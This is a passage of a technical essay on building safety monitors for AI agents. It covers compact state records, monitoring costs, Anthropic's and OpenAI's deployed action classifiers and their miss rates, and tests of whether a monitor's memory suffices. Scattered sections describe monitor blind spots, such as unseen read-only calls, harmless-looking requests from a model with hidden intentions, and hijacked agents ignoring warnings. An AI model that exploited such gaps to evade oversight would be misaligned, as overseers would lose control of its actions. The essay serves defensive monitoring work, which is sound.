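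The time to find a good plan then grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do much better.

The leak in the running example doesn't meet their condition. After the agent has read a file and started formatting its summary, every observation looks the same whether the file was confidential or not. The two beliefs "it was confidential" and "it was not" lead to identical forecasts, so γ is 0. An observer who joins during the formatting never learns whether the file was confidential, while one who saw it being opened knows. Many safety rules also depend on a single event that leaves no trace in later steps, so no fixed window is safe for them.

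A newer result, from *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), covers this case. It requires only that some method of guessing the situation from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true situation is. In the leak, each observation during the formatting fits two situations, so choosing between them by coin toss gives ρ = ½. After seven steps, the chance that every guess was wrong is below 1%.

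The planner can't observe which guess was right. If it could, it could start from the last correct guess and ignore everything earlier. Instead, it keeps a probability distribution over how long ago that guess was, and updates this at each step along with a short window. Dobson and colleagues stress that their method doesn't require old beliefs to fade. The right belief may depend on the entire history, but a small record that is easy to update can approximate it. They also show that finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

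The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of hidden facts grows. If the monitor's decisions depend on which of ten files contain confidential material, and later observations contain no information about this, each observation fits 1,024 situations and ρ drops to 1/1,024. The time limit that Dobson and colleagues prove has 1/ρ in its exponent, so it becomes far too large to be useful. Both results also require the same unavailable probabilities as the exact belief state.

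If the relevant facts are visible as they happen, a much simpler record may be enough. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a controller that must keep a system within safe limits for the whole run with a given probability. Since the rule covers the whole run, the best action can depend on the history. They add a flag ξ that starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good the first time the system leaves the safe limits:

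ξₜ₊₁ = ξₜ × [1 if the system is within the limits at t + 1, otherwise 0]

A second flag, ξₜ − ξₜ₊₁, is 1 only at the step where the first violation occurs. The sum of its expected values over all steps is the probability that the run ever breaks the rule. With these two flags and one number that accounts for the lower weight of later costs, Cordiano and colleagues obtain a Markov problem whose best policy needs no further history. This method works because their controller always sees whether the system is within its limits.

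### The token bill

Providers charge for language models by the token, which is usually a short word or part of one. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page contains about 2,500 tokens. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and each step adds that much text.

A monitor that reads each step once reads 200 × 2,500 = 0.5 million tokens. If it rereads the whole history at every step, it reads one step's text the first time, two the second time, and so on. For n steps of m tokens each, the total is

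m × n(n + 1)/2

which comes to 50.25 million tokens here. A run twice as long would cost four times as much, at 200.5 million. Its transcript would also reach one million tokens by the end, which is the most that Anthropic's larger models accept in one prompt.

Reading the whole history only at every 20th step reduces the total to 2.75 million tokens but delays the verdict. If the agent breaks a rule at step 21, the monitor detects it at step 40, 19 steps later. The average delay is 9.5 steps if violations are equally likely at every step. In the running example, all three steps of the leak usually fall between two checks.

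Caching lowers the price of rereading. After a model has processed a text, the provider can store the result and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the monitor's 0.5 million new tokens and 49.75 million cached tokens together cost as much as about 5.5 million tokens at full price.

In December 2026, a tenth of the normal input price is still a common rate for reading cached text. An OpenAI price list shows this rate for every chat model. Anthropic charges a tenth on most models, but 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for a five-minute cache, or twice the normal price for a one-hour cache.

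The table applies Anthropic's prices, with the five-minute cache, to the 200-step run. It leaves out the monitor's instructions and its output.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens | Opus 5.5, no cache | Opus 5.5, with cache | Haiku 5.5, with cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | 0.5 million | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.05 |
| The last ten steps, at every step | 4.9 million | $19.55 | $19.55 | $0.49 |
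| The whole history, at every step | 50.25 million | $201.00 | $12.45 | $2.67 |
| The whole history, at every 20th step | 2.75 million | $11.00 | $2.95 | $0.37 |

On Opus 5.5, a ten-step window costs more than the full history, and so does a seven-step window. The window's first step changes every time, so each prompt begins with different text from the last and can't reuse the cache. A designer who wants a window for other reasons can keep most of the caching discount by letting the window grow for a while and then dropping many old steps at once.

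On Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, the window is much cheaper than the full history. Anthropic charges five times as much per token when a Haiku prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of it is cached. The run passes that limit after step 40. OpenAI similarly doubles its prices for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The run reaches that length at step 109, and the full history with caching then costs about $94, compared with $5 for reading each step alone.

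Keeping the full history costs about 6 times as much as reading each step alone on Opus 5.5, 19 times on GPT-6 Astra and 53 times on Haiku 5.5. A designer who plans to save money with a small model should first check its price for long prompts.

The cache also has to last until the next check. If 20 steps take longer than five minutes, the monitor on Opus 5.5 needs the one-hour cache, which raises the cost of checking every 20th step from $2.95 to $4.45.

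The monitor's output also costs money. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, 200 verdicts on Opus 5.5 cost another $2, as much as reading every step once. If the agent has to wait for each verdict, 200 checks at two seconds each would also add almost seven minutes to the run. Even then, a language model can overlook evidence in a long transcript that fits entirely into its prompt.

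### What deployed monitors read

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Neither monitor reads the full history at every step.

Claude Code's classifier skips most routine steps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project normally run without a check. The classifier checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

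According to Anthropic's documentation, each check sends the classifier part of the transcript and the pending action. The classifier sees user messages, the project's standing instructions and tool calls, except read-only calls such as file reads and searches. If the agent runs a script it wrote earlier, the classifier can find the script's text in the call that created it. But in the running example, if the agent opened the confidential file with the ordinary read tool, the classifier would see the summary's text but not its source. An operator can supply this kind of missing information by attaching a note to the tool result, and the classifier reads the note as information from the application.

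Sometimes Claude Code adds a missing fact to the current observation. One default rule blocks a command that deletes everything under a folder if the command gives the folder only as a variable whose value the classifier can't find in the transcript. The agent can then rerun the command with the full path written out. Before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and shows the classifier the result.

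Anthropic also tried showing the classifier tool results and the agent's own messages, but the classifier then did worse on a set of cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The set contained only 52 real cases, which depended mostly on what the user had authorised. For a rule about confidential files, the deciding fact might appear only in a tool result.

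The classifier works in two stages to save on output. The first stage answers with a single token and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same transcript, most of which is by then in the cache. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls, while the full pipeline blocked 0.4%. But the share of the 52 real violations that got through rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as authorisation for the action.

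At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, a run with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false block if errors were independent. Claude Code therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block, and hands the decision to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. But the classifier didn't need the history to recognize that these commands were dangerous, so the study provides little evidence of how well it uses old steps.

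OpenAI's monitor for Codex checks an action only when the agent asks to leave its sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the monitor as a language-model agent that receives a compact transcript and the exact request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the monitor typically sees relevant tool outputs and the messages that the agent showed the user. It can also look up missing information, but rarely does.

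*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

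At that rate, a 200-step run would need about 14 reviews. If the reviews were evenly spaced and the reviewer read the whole history each time, they would take about 3.75 million tokens without a cache. That is not much more than checking every 20th step would take, and the reviewer judges each reviewed action before the agent carries it out.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run harmful code. These rates cover only actions that reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where actions do not go to the reviewer.

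Developers also monitor agents without making them wait. A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company, and an April report from Anthropic treats asynchronous monitoring separately from classifiers that block actions. In the public product, the main agent can delegate part of a task to a helper called a subagent. After the subagent finishes, the classifier also reviews all of its actions together. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the subagent's report, but it can't undo what the subagent did.

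When a user tells Claude Code not to push any code, the software doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the classifier has to find the message again every time. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the restriction can disappear when the software shortens the context. For a hard guarantee, it advises users to add a rule that denies the action, because that rule stays in force whatever happens to the transcript.

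## Keeping only the facts the rule needs

A compact state is a middle option between the single observation and the whole transcript. It is a small record that the monitor updates at each step without rereading anything. For many rules, the designer can work out from the rule's wording what the record should contain.

### From a rule to a record

Take the rule "no external email after reading a confidential file". The designer goes through five stages:

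1. Write the rule precisely enough that two people would agree on every case. (Does a calendar invitation with an attachment count as an email?)
2. List the past facts it mentions. Here there is one, whether the agent has read a confidential file.
3. Give each fact a variable and a starting value.
4. Define how each step changes each variable.
5. Check that every update uses only the old record and the latest step.

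The fifth stage is easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule permits at most three refunds in any 50 consecutive steps, and the monitor stores the number of refunds in the last 50. With each new step, the oldest one drops out of the window. If that step was a refund, the monitor must lower the count by one, but the count doesn't show which steps were refunds. Storing the step numbers of the three latest refunds solves this. A new refund is allowed as long as the oldest of the three is at least 50 steps back.

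Fong puts the check into a formula. If α(w) is the record after history w, then for any two histories w and w′ and any next step a,

α(w) = α(w′) ⇒ α(wa) = α(w′a)

Two histories with the same record must still have the same record after the same next step. The refund count fails this test. If one run made its only refund 50 steps ago and another made its only refund ten steps ago, both counts are 1. After one more step without a refund, the first count should drop to 0 because that refund is now too old to count, but the second should still be 1.

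A monitor that stores nothing passes the test, because its record never changes. So the designer also has to check that the record is enough to decide whether the next step breaks the rule. If two histories leave the same record, any given next step must break the rule after both histories or after neither.

### Flags

For rules about what has or hasn't happened, software can derive the updates. Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, wrote a program at NASA that turns such rules into monitors. The designer writes the rule in past-time temporal logic, which adds operators such as "F has been true at some point" to ordinary logic. The program works because the current value of each operator depends only on the current step and on values from one step earlier. For "has ever happened", the update is

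ever(F) now = F now, or ever(F) one step ago

This is the flag for the leak, with F standing for "the agent reads a confidential file". Another operator, written [F, G), is true if F has happened and G has not happened since:

[F, G) now = (F now, or [F, G) one step ago) and not G now

A monitor can keep a single flag for a rule such as "send a refund only if a manager has approved it since the amount last changed". An approval switches the flag on and a change of amount switches it off.

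Havelund and Roşu work through an example in which they split a rule into nine parts and first store the truth value of all nine from the previous step. They then point out that the next step uses only three of these values, one for each temporal operator. The monitor therefore has to keep only three bits, however long the run gets, and its work per step depends only on the length of the rule.

The designer still has to choose the flag's starting value. Havelund and Roşu assume that everything before monitoring began was the same as at the first observed step. This is risky for a leak monitor that starts halfway through a run, since the agent may have read a confidential file earlier. Starting the flag at "yes" avoids missing an earlier read, but then the monitor blocks every external email.

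Coding agents have many rules of this form. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs inside the operating system. One of its rules stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. This is the [F, G) operator again, with a passed test as F and an edit as G. Because the monitor sits below the agent's tools, it also catches a commit hidden in a script.

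### Countdowns

A monitor checking a rule such as "delete the temporary copy within ten steps" has to keep track of whether the deletion is still due. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues handle deadlines with an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed list of states. It stays in "idle" until something triggers the rule, then enters "wait(K)", where K is the number of steps allowed. Each step without the required response lowers the number by one, and the response returns the automaton to "idle". If a step passes in "wait(0)" without the response, the automaton moves to "violation" and stays there.

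One traffic rule gives a car ten seconds to start moving after the light turns green, if nothing is in the way. The software checks ten times a second, so the time limit is K = 100 checks. The automaton for this rule has K + 3 states: "idle", "violation" and K + 1 waiting states. The monitor needs seven bits to store which of these 103 states it is in.

As published, the automaton is one step too lenient. The trigger puts it in "wait(K)", and it reaches "violation" after K + 1 steps without a response instead of K. Starting the countdown at K − 1 would fix this. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters at a green light, but it matters more under another of the paper's rules, which gives the car only two steps to stop at a red light.

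One countdown is enough if a single response settles every open obligation, because the oldest deadline always expires first. If an agent makes three temporary copies and has to delete each one, the monitor needs three countdowns.

### Budgets

Some harm builds up gradually, as when an agent gives away too much money in small refunds. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, train agents to stay within a total limit on such harm. Each step has a cost of zero or more, and the whole run has a safety budget d. They add the remaining budget z to the agent's state:

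zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost of step t) / γ, with z₀ = d

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With a budget of 100, a cost of 60 and γ = 0.9, the remaining budget becomes (100 − 60) / 0.9 = 44.4, because a cost at the next step counts nine tenths as much. An operator limiting refunds would normally want γ = 1, since money lost at step 200 matters as much as money lost at step 1. The formula then gives the original budget minus the costs so far.

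The new balance depends only on the old balance and the latest step, so earlier steps don't need to be stored. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best policy for their modified problem needs only the original state and z. An agent trained this way can become more careful as the budget runs low, and it can work with budgets it wasn't trained on because d is just a starting value.

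The method assumes that costs are never negative. If customers can pay refunds back, a run might exceed its budget at step 50 and be within it again at step 60, so the designer has to decide whether that counts as a violation.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same variable while a language model writes an answer. The fifth stage of the procedure fails here because the harm done by the next word depends on everything before it, whereas a refund's cost is printed in the tool call. The paper's cost function therefore takes the prompt and the whole answer so far as input, which makes the state the full text plus the budget.

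By their theorem, a policy that solves the modified problem at finite expected cost is safe with probability one. The practical version, which searches for good continuations, produced safe answers 91.04% of the time with the Alpaca-7B model and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3.

### Labels that follow data

A single flag for the whole run also blocks harmless emails such as the lunch menu. To permit those, the monitor has to track where each piece of data came from. Information-flow control, a decades-old method in computer security, does this by attaching labels to data and passing them on to anything derived from that data.

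In the simplest scheme, a label is either "public" or "secret", and anything made from a secret input is secret. *Flowsh* (2026) reviews this scheme before applying labels to agents. Richer labels can list the users allowed to read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla another, then only Ben may read a summary of both. In either scheme, the monitor computes the new label from the labels of the inputs, without using the earlier steps.

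The labels take little memory or processing time. Zheng and colleagues store up to 64 labels for each process, file or network connection in one 64-bit number. When data moves, the system combines two of these numbers in one machine instruction. With 32 rules active, their whole monitor slowed a replay of recorded agent work by 1.9%.

A monitor can see where data goes when a program copies a file, but when a language model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, nobody can easily tell which documents it drew on. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of every input. This leads to label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

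Many designs in effect keep one label for the agent's whole context. In *SPA* (2026), this label combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen, and the monitor checks each tool call against it. Dhodapkar and Pishori's running maximum of data sensitivity is a similar record. With a single label, the monitor blocks the lunch menu again. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the context label can quickly become too restrictive.

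One remedy is to keep sensitive or untrusted text out of the planning model's context. In a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planner refers to such text by name without seeing its contents. This works for "forward the report to Ana" but not for "read the report and decide who should get it".

Another approach is to add a second check before a message is sent. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), reading any sensitive record raises the label of the agent's working memory, and a separate checker decides whether a message may still be sent. The checker gets two fixed inputs and can only answer "safe" or "blocked", which limits what an attacker can do through it. It can still be wrong, so the guarantee is weaker than what the labels alone would give. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a third approach, labels that estimate how much an output reveals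 about each input.

### Evidence that adds up

Flags and labels suit facts that settle the matter. Often a step is only slightly suspicious, and the monitor has to combine many weak clues. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a way to do this with one stored number in the 1940s. Let p₁(x) be the probability of step x in violating runs, and p₀(x) its probability in safe runs. The monitor starts at zero and adds the logarithm of their ratio at each step:

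Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + ln [p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)]

Suppose 6% of steps in violating runs open a file outside the project, compared with 2% in safe runs. Each such step adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the run's score, and every other step subtracts about 0.04. If the operator accepts false positives in about 1% of safe runs and misses in about 10% of violating ones, Wald's test flags the run when the score reaches ln(0.9 / 0.01) = 4.50. Five such steps in quick succession are enough to reach that threshold.

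But the formula assumes that steps are independent once we know whether the run is safe. An agent that tries the same file five times because it keeps getting an error message also scores 5.5, although the four retries add almost no new evidence. A score of 5.5 means the evidence is 243 to 1, when it is really closer to 3 to 1. The designer can correct this by using the probability of each step given the previous one, but then the record must also include the previous step.

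Wald's test also assumes that a run is either violating or safe from the beginning. With these numbers, it would declare the run safe and stop after 56 ordinary steps, so it would miss an agent that a malicious web page hijacks at step 100. A common fix is to keep the test running and never let the score fall below zero, so that a long stretch of ordinary steps can't offset later evidence of a violation.

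### Storing a state and learning what follows it

All of these variables take little storage. Twenty flags take 20 bits. If the monitor only gives verdicts, it needs no other record of past steps, since the update rules already determine how each step changes each flag.

Prediction requires much more data. Twenty flags have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a monitor that learns from recorded runs may have to estimate what tends to follow each one. If every combination could follow every other, it would have to estimate about a trillion probabilities. Real runs visit far fewer combinations. When flags can only switch on, for instance, a run passes through at most 21. An archive of 1,000 such runs therefore covers at most 2% of the combinations, and the monitor has no data on the rest.

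A designer who wants predictions therefore has a reason to leave out any variable the rule doesn't need. The countdown is an exception because, although it multiplies the number of states, the rule determines how it changes, so there is nothing extra to learn. *ProbGuard* makes use of this.

### How ProbGuard predicts violations

*ProbGuard* takes its predicates (true-or-false facts) from the wording of the rule. For the stove rule, the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Someone has to write code to read these values from the environment, which took about 200 lines of Python for the household agent and 250 for the self-driving car.

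From its counts of recorded moves, the software then builds a Markov chain, a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state. It adds one to the count of every move that the designer considers possible, so that a move doesn't get a probability of zero just because nobody has seen it yet:

P(i → j) = (moves from i to j + 1) / (moves from i + number of possible moves from i)

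Adding one to each count changes the probabilities a lot when there is little data. If the recordings contain eight moves from a state, all to the same next state, and four next states are possible, the three unseen ones still get a probability of 8.3% each.

For a rule with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues pair each state of the chain with each state of the countdown automaton. A pair might be "green light, car not moving" and "40 steps left". The software calculates the probability that the run will never reach "violation" from the current pair. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes, so a higher θ makes it stricter. In one example, the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

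Pairing the states tracks the time left, but the chain's probabilities stay the same throughout the countdown. If drivers become more likely to move off the longer the light has been green, the prediction doesn't account for it.

In the household test, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the agent on simulated chores from SafeAgentBench. They compared halting the agent with re-prompting it, which means showing it the warning and letting it continue.

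| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompting | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points, to 2.60%, and completed tasks by 49 points, to 10.42%. The unsafe rate should be read alongside the completion rate, because a monitor that halted every run at the first step would reach 0% unsafe. Re-prompting looks much better. It removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks, and it beat halting at θ = 0.5 on both measures. But it depends on the agent taking the advice, and an agent that has been hijacked or has its own aims might not.

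The driving test ran in the Apollo simulator, whose driving software isn't a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested it on safe drives, where it raised false alarms in 0% of cases at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also flagged every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, the only one of the three settings without false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision, and three of the seven came less than a second before. The household thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 would be useless for driving, so an operator has to set θ separately for each kind of work.

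### What the guarantee covers

*ProbGuard* guarantees that, given enough recorded runs, the learned chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each, but the experiments used 30.

The same guarantee would take an impractical number of runs for driving, because a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. A weaker guarantee needs 185 to 1,016 runs, again compared with 30. It drops the ones added to the counts, so the monitor treats any move missing from the recordings as impossible, which is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to catch rare events.

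Even with enough runs, an error of up to 0.1 is large when the threshold is 0.9. If a situation has a 99% chance of staying safe, the monitor could estimate 89% and step in.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't cover an abstraction whose predicates leave out something relevant. In the summary.txt example, a chain that doesn't store the summary's source would still give every run a 5% chance of a leak after a million recordings, though the estimate would be more precise.

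### Records that are nearly enough

Most compact states omit something slightly relevant. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) work out how much such omissions can reduce performance. They treat a record as exact if it predicts both the immediate reward and its own next value as well as the full history does.

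A record can be exact without describing the whole situation. In one example, a machine wears out unseen between inspections, and the operator decides when to inspect, repair or replace it. The operator needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then, and can keep this record without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

For an approximate record, let ε be the largest error in predicting the immediate reward, and δ the largest error in predicting the record's next value. (These are different quantities from the ε and δ in *ProbGuard*.) If both stay the same throughout, then with T steps to go, the error in the forecast of the total reward is at most

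Tε + (T − 1)ρδ

where ρ depends on the range of possible totals and on how we measure δ.

For a monitor, a violation can count as a reward of −1 and everything else as zero, so the forecast is minus the probability of a violation. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, ρ is ½. If immediate violations can be predicted perfectly from the record, so that ε = 0, and δ is 0.001, the predicted chance of a violation over 200 steps could be off by up to 10 percentage points. With δ = 0.01, the limit rises to 99.5 points, which makes the guarantee worthless. If the monitor also uses this forecast to choose its interventions, the limit on its loss compared with the best policy is twice as large.

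The bound describes the worst case, where all errors go in the same direction, while real errors partly cancel. ε and δ must also hold for every possible history, including rare ones. In the summary.txt example, the forecast from the record for the next step is 5%, but the true probability is 50% for some runs, so ε is at least 0.45 however rare those runs are.

Subramanian and colleagues propose learning the record from data by minimizing a weighted average of ε² and δ². In practice, training reduces the average error over the recorded runs. A fact that matters in one run out of 10,000 barely affects that average, so a learned record may well drop it.

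### What limited memory can enforce

A record either separates two histories that need different verdicts or it doesn't, so verdicts don't get gradually worse. Fong ranks monitors by what they remember, from the full history down to nothing, and proves that a monitor whose record makes strictly finer distinctions can enforce strictly more rules.

A monitor that remembers which events have occurred, but not their order, stores less than the full history and can still enforce several well-known security policies. Under one, a program that opens a network connection counts as a browser from then on and may no longer read the user's files. Under another, the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads untrusted data loses the right to change trusted data. The low-water-mark policy would suit an agent that browses the web, because an instruction planted in a web page could then do less damage.

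A monitor that stores only the set of past events can't enforce a rule that a document may go out only if a review followed its latest change, because "edited, then reviewed" and "reviewed, then edited" produce the same set. Fong's solution is to delete a document's earlier events whenever a new one arrives. The set then contains only the latest event for each document, which is enough to enforce the rule.

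A monitor that stores only a set of past events can't enforce every rule, even if it can forget events. With two kinds of event, there are eight possible three-step sequences but only four possible sets, so at least two sequences must leave the monitor with the same set, whatever it forgets. Fong constructs a rule that requires a different continuation after each of the eight sequences, so no such monitor can enforce it.

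### Harms that are hard to write as rules

One objection is that many harms can't be written as rules about recorded events. For example, nobody has a list of the steps that amount to manipulating a customer or quietly undermining a project.

Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 instructions from the files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They judged that 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as explaining a change before making it. Another 38% required reading file contents, 29% required looking at one event, and 16% depended on earlier events. At least one instruction of the last kind appeared in 81% of the projects.

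Most of these instructions concern something a program could observe. But the sample contains only what developers thought to write down, so it leaves out harms that nobody foresaw.

Turning an instruction into a working rule is also error-prone. Of the instructions about earlier events, 95% left out a detail, such as which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues had a language model fill in these details and write the rules, then tested 38 of the rules on 190 recorded traces. Their monitor detected 77.2% of the violations, while three monitors given only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. It also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 traces that contained no violations, 17 times because a rule was too broad. When the model revised its rules using the missed violations, detection rose to 94.7%. This was measured on the same traces, so detection on new ones could be lower.

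When detecting a harm takes judgment, a language model can supply the value of a variable. The model reads one step and answers a question such as "does this message put pressure on the customer?", and the monitor stores the answer as a flag or a cost. The record stays small, and nobody has to define pressure in code.

But the errors then accumulate. If the model wrongly answers yes on 1% of harmless steps and the flag never switches off, the flag will be on in 87% of safe runs after 200 steps, assuming the errors are independent. A budget is less sensitive to such errors, because one wrong answer uses up only part of it. The designer can also have a stronger model check the step that first switches the flag on. A missed step is harder to correct, because the monitor never rechecks it.

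Some harms arise only from a combination of steps. Ten answers may each reveal a harmless detail about a patient and together identify her. If no one anticipated this, the monitor has no variable for it, and the evidence survives only in the transcript. The transcript is therefore worth keeping even if the monitor never reads it, and for a 200-step run it takes up only about two megabytes.

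## Testing whether the chosen state is enough

A designer can test a chosen state in three ways. A history swap keeps the state fixed, changes the earlier steps and checks whether the correct verdict changes. A prediction test uses recorded runs to check whether the past still improves the forecast once the state is known. A detection test compares, at the same false-positive rate, two monitors that differ only in how much history they keep. A history swap needs only the rule and two made-up histories, while a detection test needs many labelled runs.

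### Swapping the history

A designer can test a chosen state by taking one step from a recorded run and writing down everything the monitor would have when judging it. The designer then writes two histories that both lead to exactly this state and applies the rule to each by hand. If the verdicts differ, the state is not enough. The confidential-file and press-release histories are such a pair, because the monitor receives the same email call after both.

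One pair like this shows that the state is not enough, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is, since the designer may not have thought of the right history. The two states must also match in every detail, including file sizes and times, and even careful checking can miss a difference, as it did with Xu's handwritten values.

The swap can also be applied to stored records. Dhodapkar and Pishori keep three entries: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its latest action can be undone. Under their rules, a run becomes a violation when the data is "sensitive" or worse, the tool is "network" and the action is "irreversible". An agent that reads customer records and emails them outside the company meets all three conditions. So does an agent that emails a press release, then reads customer records,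 then permanently deletes a temporary file. Both runs produce the same record, but only the first agent leaked anything. The record therefore fails the swap for the rule "customer data must not leave the company". Adding a flag for whether the agent has sent anything outside since it first read sensitive data would separate these two runs.

### Does the past improve the forecast?

Suppose a company's recorded runs contain 200 visits to the state "compose email". In half of them, the agent had read a secret earlier in the run. The table shows invented counts of what happened at the next step. (A violation can also follow without a secret, for instance if the agent sends a price list to the wrong customer.)

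| Earlier in the run | Violation followed | No violation followed | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read a secret | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Agent read no secret | 2 | 98 | 100 |

If "compose email" had the Markov property, the earlier read would make no difference and both rows would share one probability. The best estimate of it is 62/200, or 31%, so we would expect about 31 violations in each row. The likelihood-ratio statistic G measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones:

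G = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

G = 2 × [60 ln(60/31) + 40 ln(40/69) + 2 ln(2/31) + 98 ln(98/69)]

G = 2 × (39.6 − 21.8 − 5.5 + 34.4) ≈ 93

The sum in the brackets is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The counts are about 10²⁰ times as probable if the two rows have separate probabilities of 60% and 2% as if both have 31%.

Two probabilities always fit the data at least as well as one, so G can be positive even when the past is irrelevant. *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* (Anderson and Goodman, 1957) derives tests that allow for this. The second probability adds one free parameter, so G has one degree of freedom. If the past made no difference, G would exceed 10.8 only about once in a thousand tests. A value of 93 leaves no reasonable doubt that the past matters, so the designer should add the flag "has read a secret" to the state and repeat the test with the next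 candidate fact.

The same method can compare longer and shorter memories. For S states, a comparison between a memory of k steps and a longer one of m steps has

(Sᵐ − Sᵏ)(S − 1)

degrees of freedom, according to Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models*. That is 80 for one step against two with five states. To show why the correction is necessary, Singer and colleagues simulated web users who clicked at random among 26 options. Models with longer memories still fitted these clicks better, although there was nothing to remember.

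Some researchers use a score that penalizes each extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a penalty of 2, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the logarithm of the number of observations, or 5.3 for 200 visits. The flag in the example improves the fit by much more than either penalty. Singer and colleagues note that in closer cases, AIC can choose too long a memory no matter how much data there is, while BIC chooses the right length given enough data but does badly on small samples.

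Tests of this kind often add only the previous state, which may contain no information about a secret the agent read ten steps ago. Testing the facts the rule depends on, such as whether the agent has ever read a secret, is safer.

A model can also match some features of the data but fail to capture how the next state depends on earlier ones. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents software that fits Markov chains to agent logs and checks them in two ways. It compares the predicted and observed times to success, and it uses AIC to test whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. On 15 simulated data sets with this dependence, AIC rejected the simple chain in all 15, but the comparison of times rejected it in none.

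Another check multiplies the table of one-step probabilities by itself. For a Markov chain, the result should match the observed frequencies two steps ahead. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to states inferred from language models' reasoning, together with a BIC test, which selected one step of memory in most runs of reasoning models. But some processes with longer memory also pass the two-step check. Suppose an agent makes backups in rounds of three. It flips a coin to choose server A or B for each of the first two, then uses A for the third if they went to the same server and B if they didn't. The server choices for any two backups are independent, so the two-step table matches, yet the first two choices in a round determine the third.

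### Rare states and repeated tests

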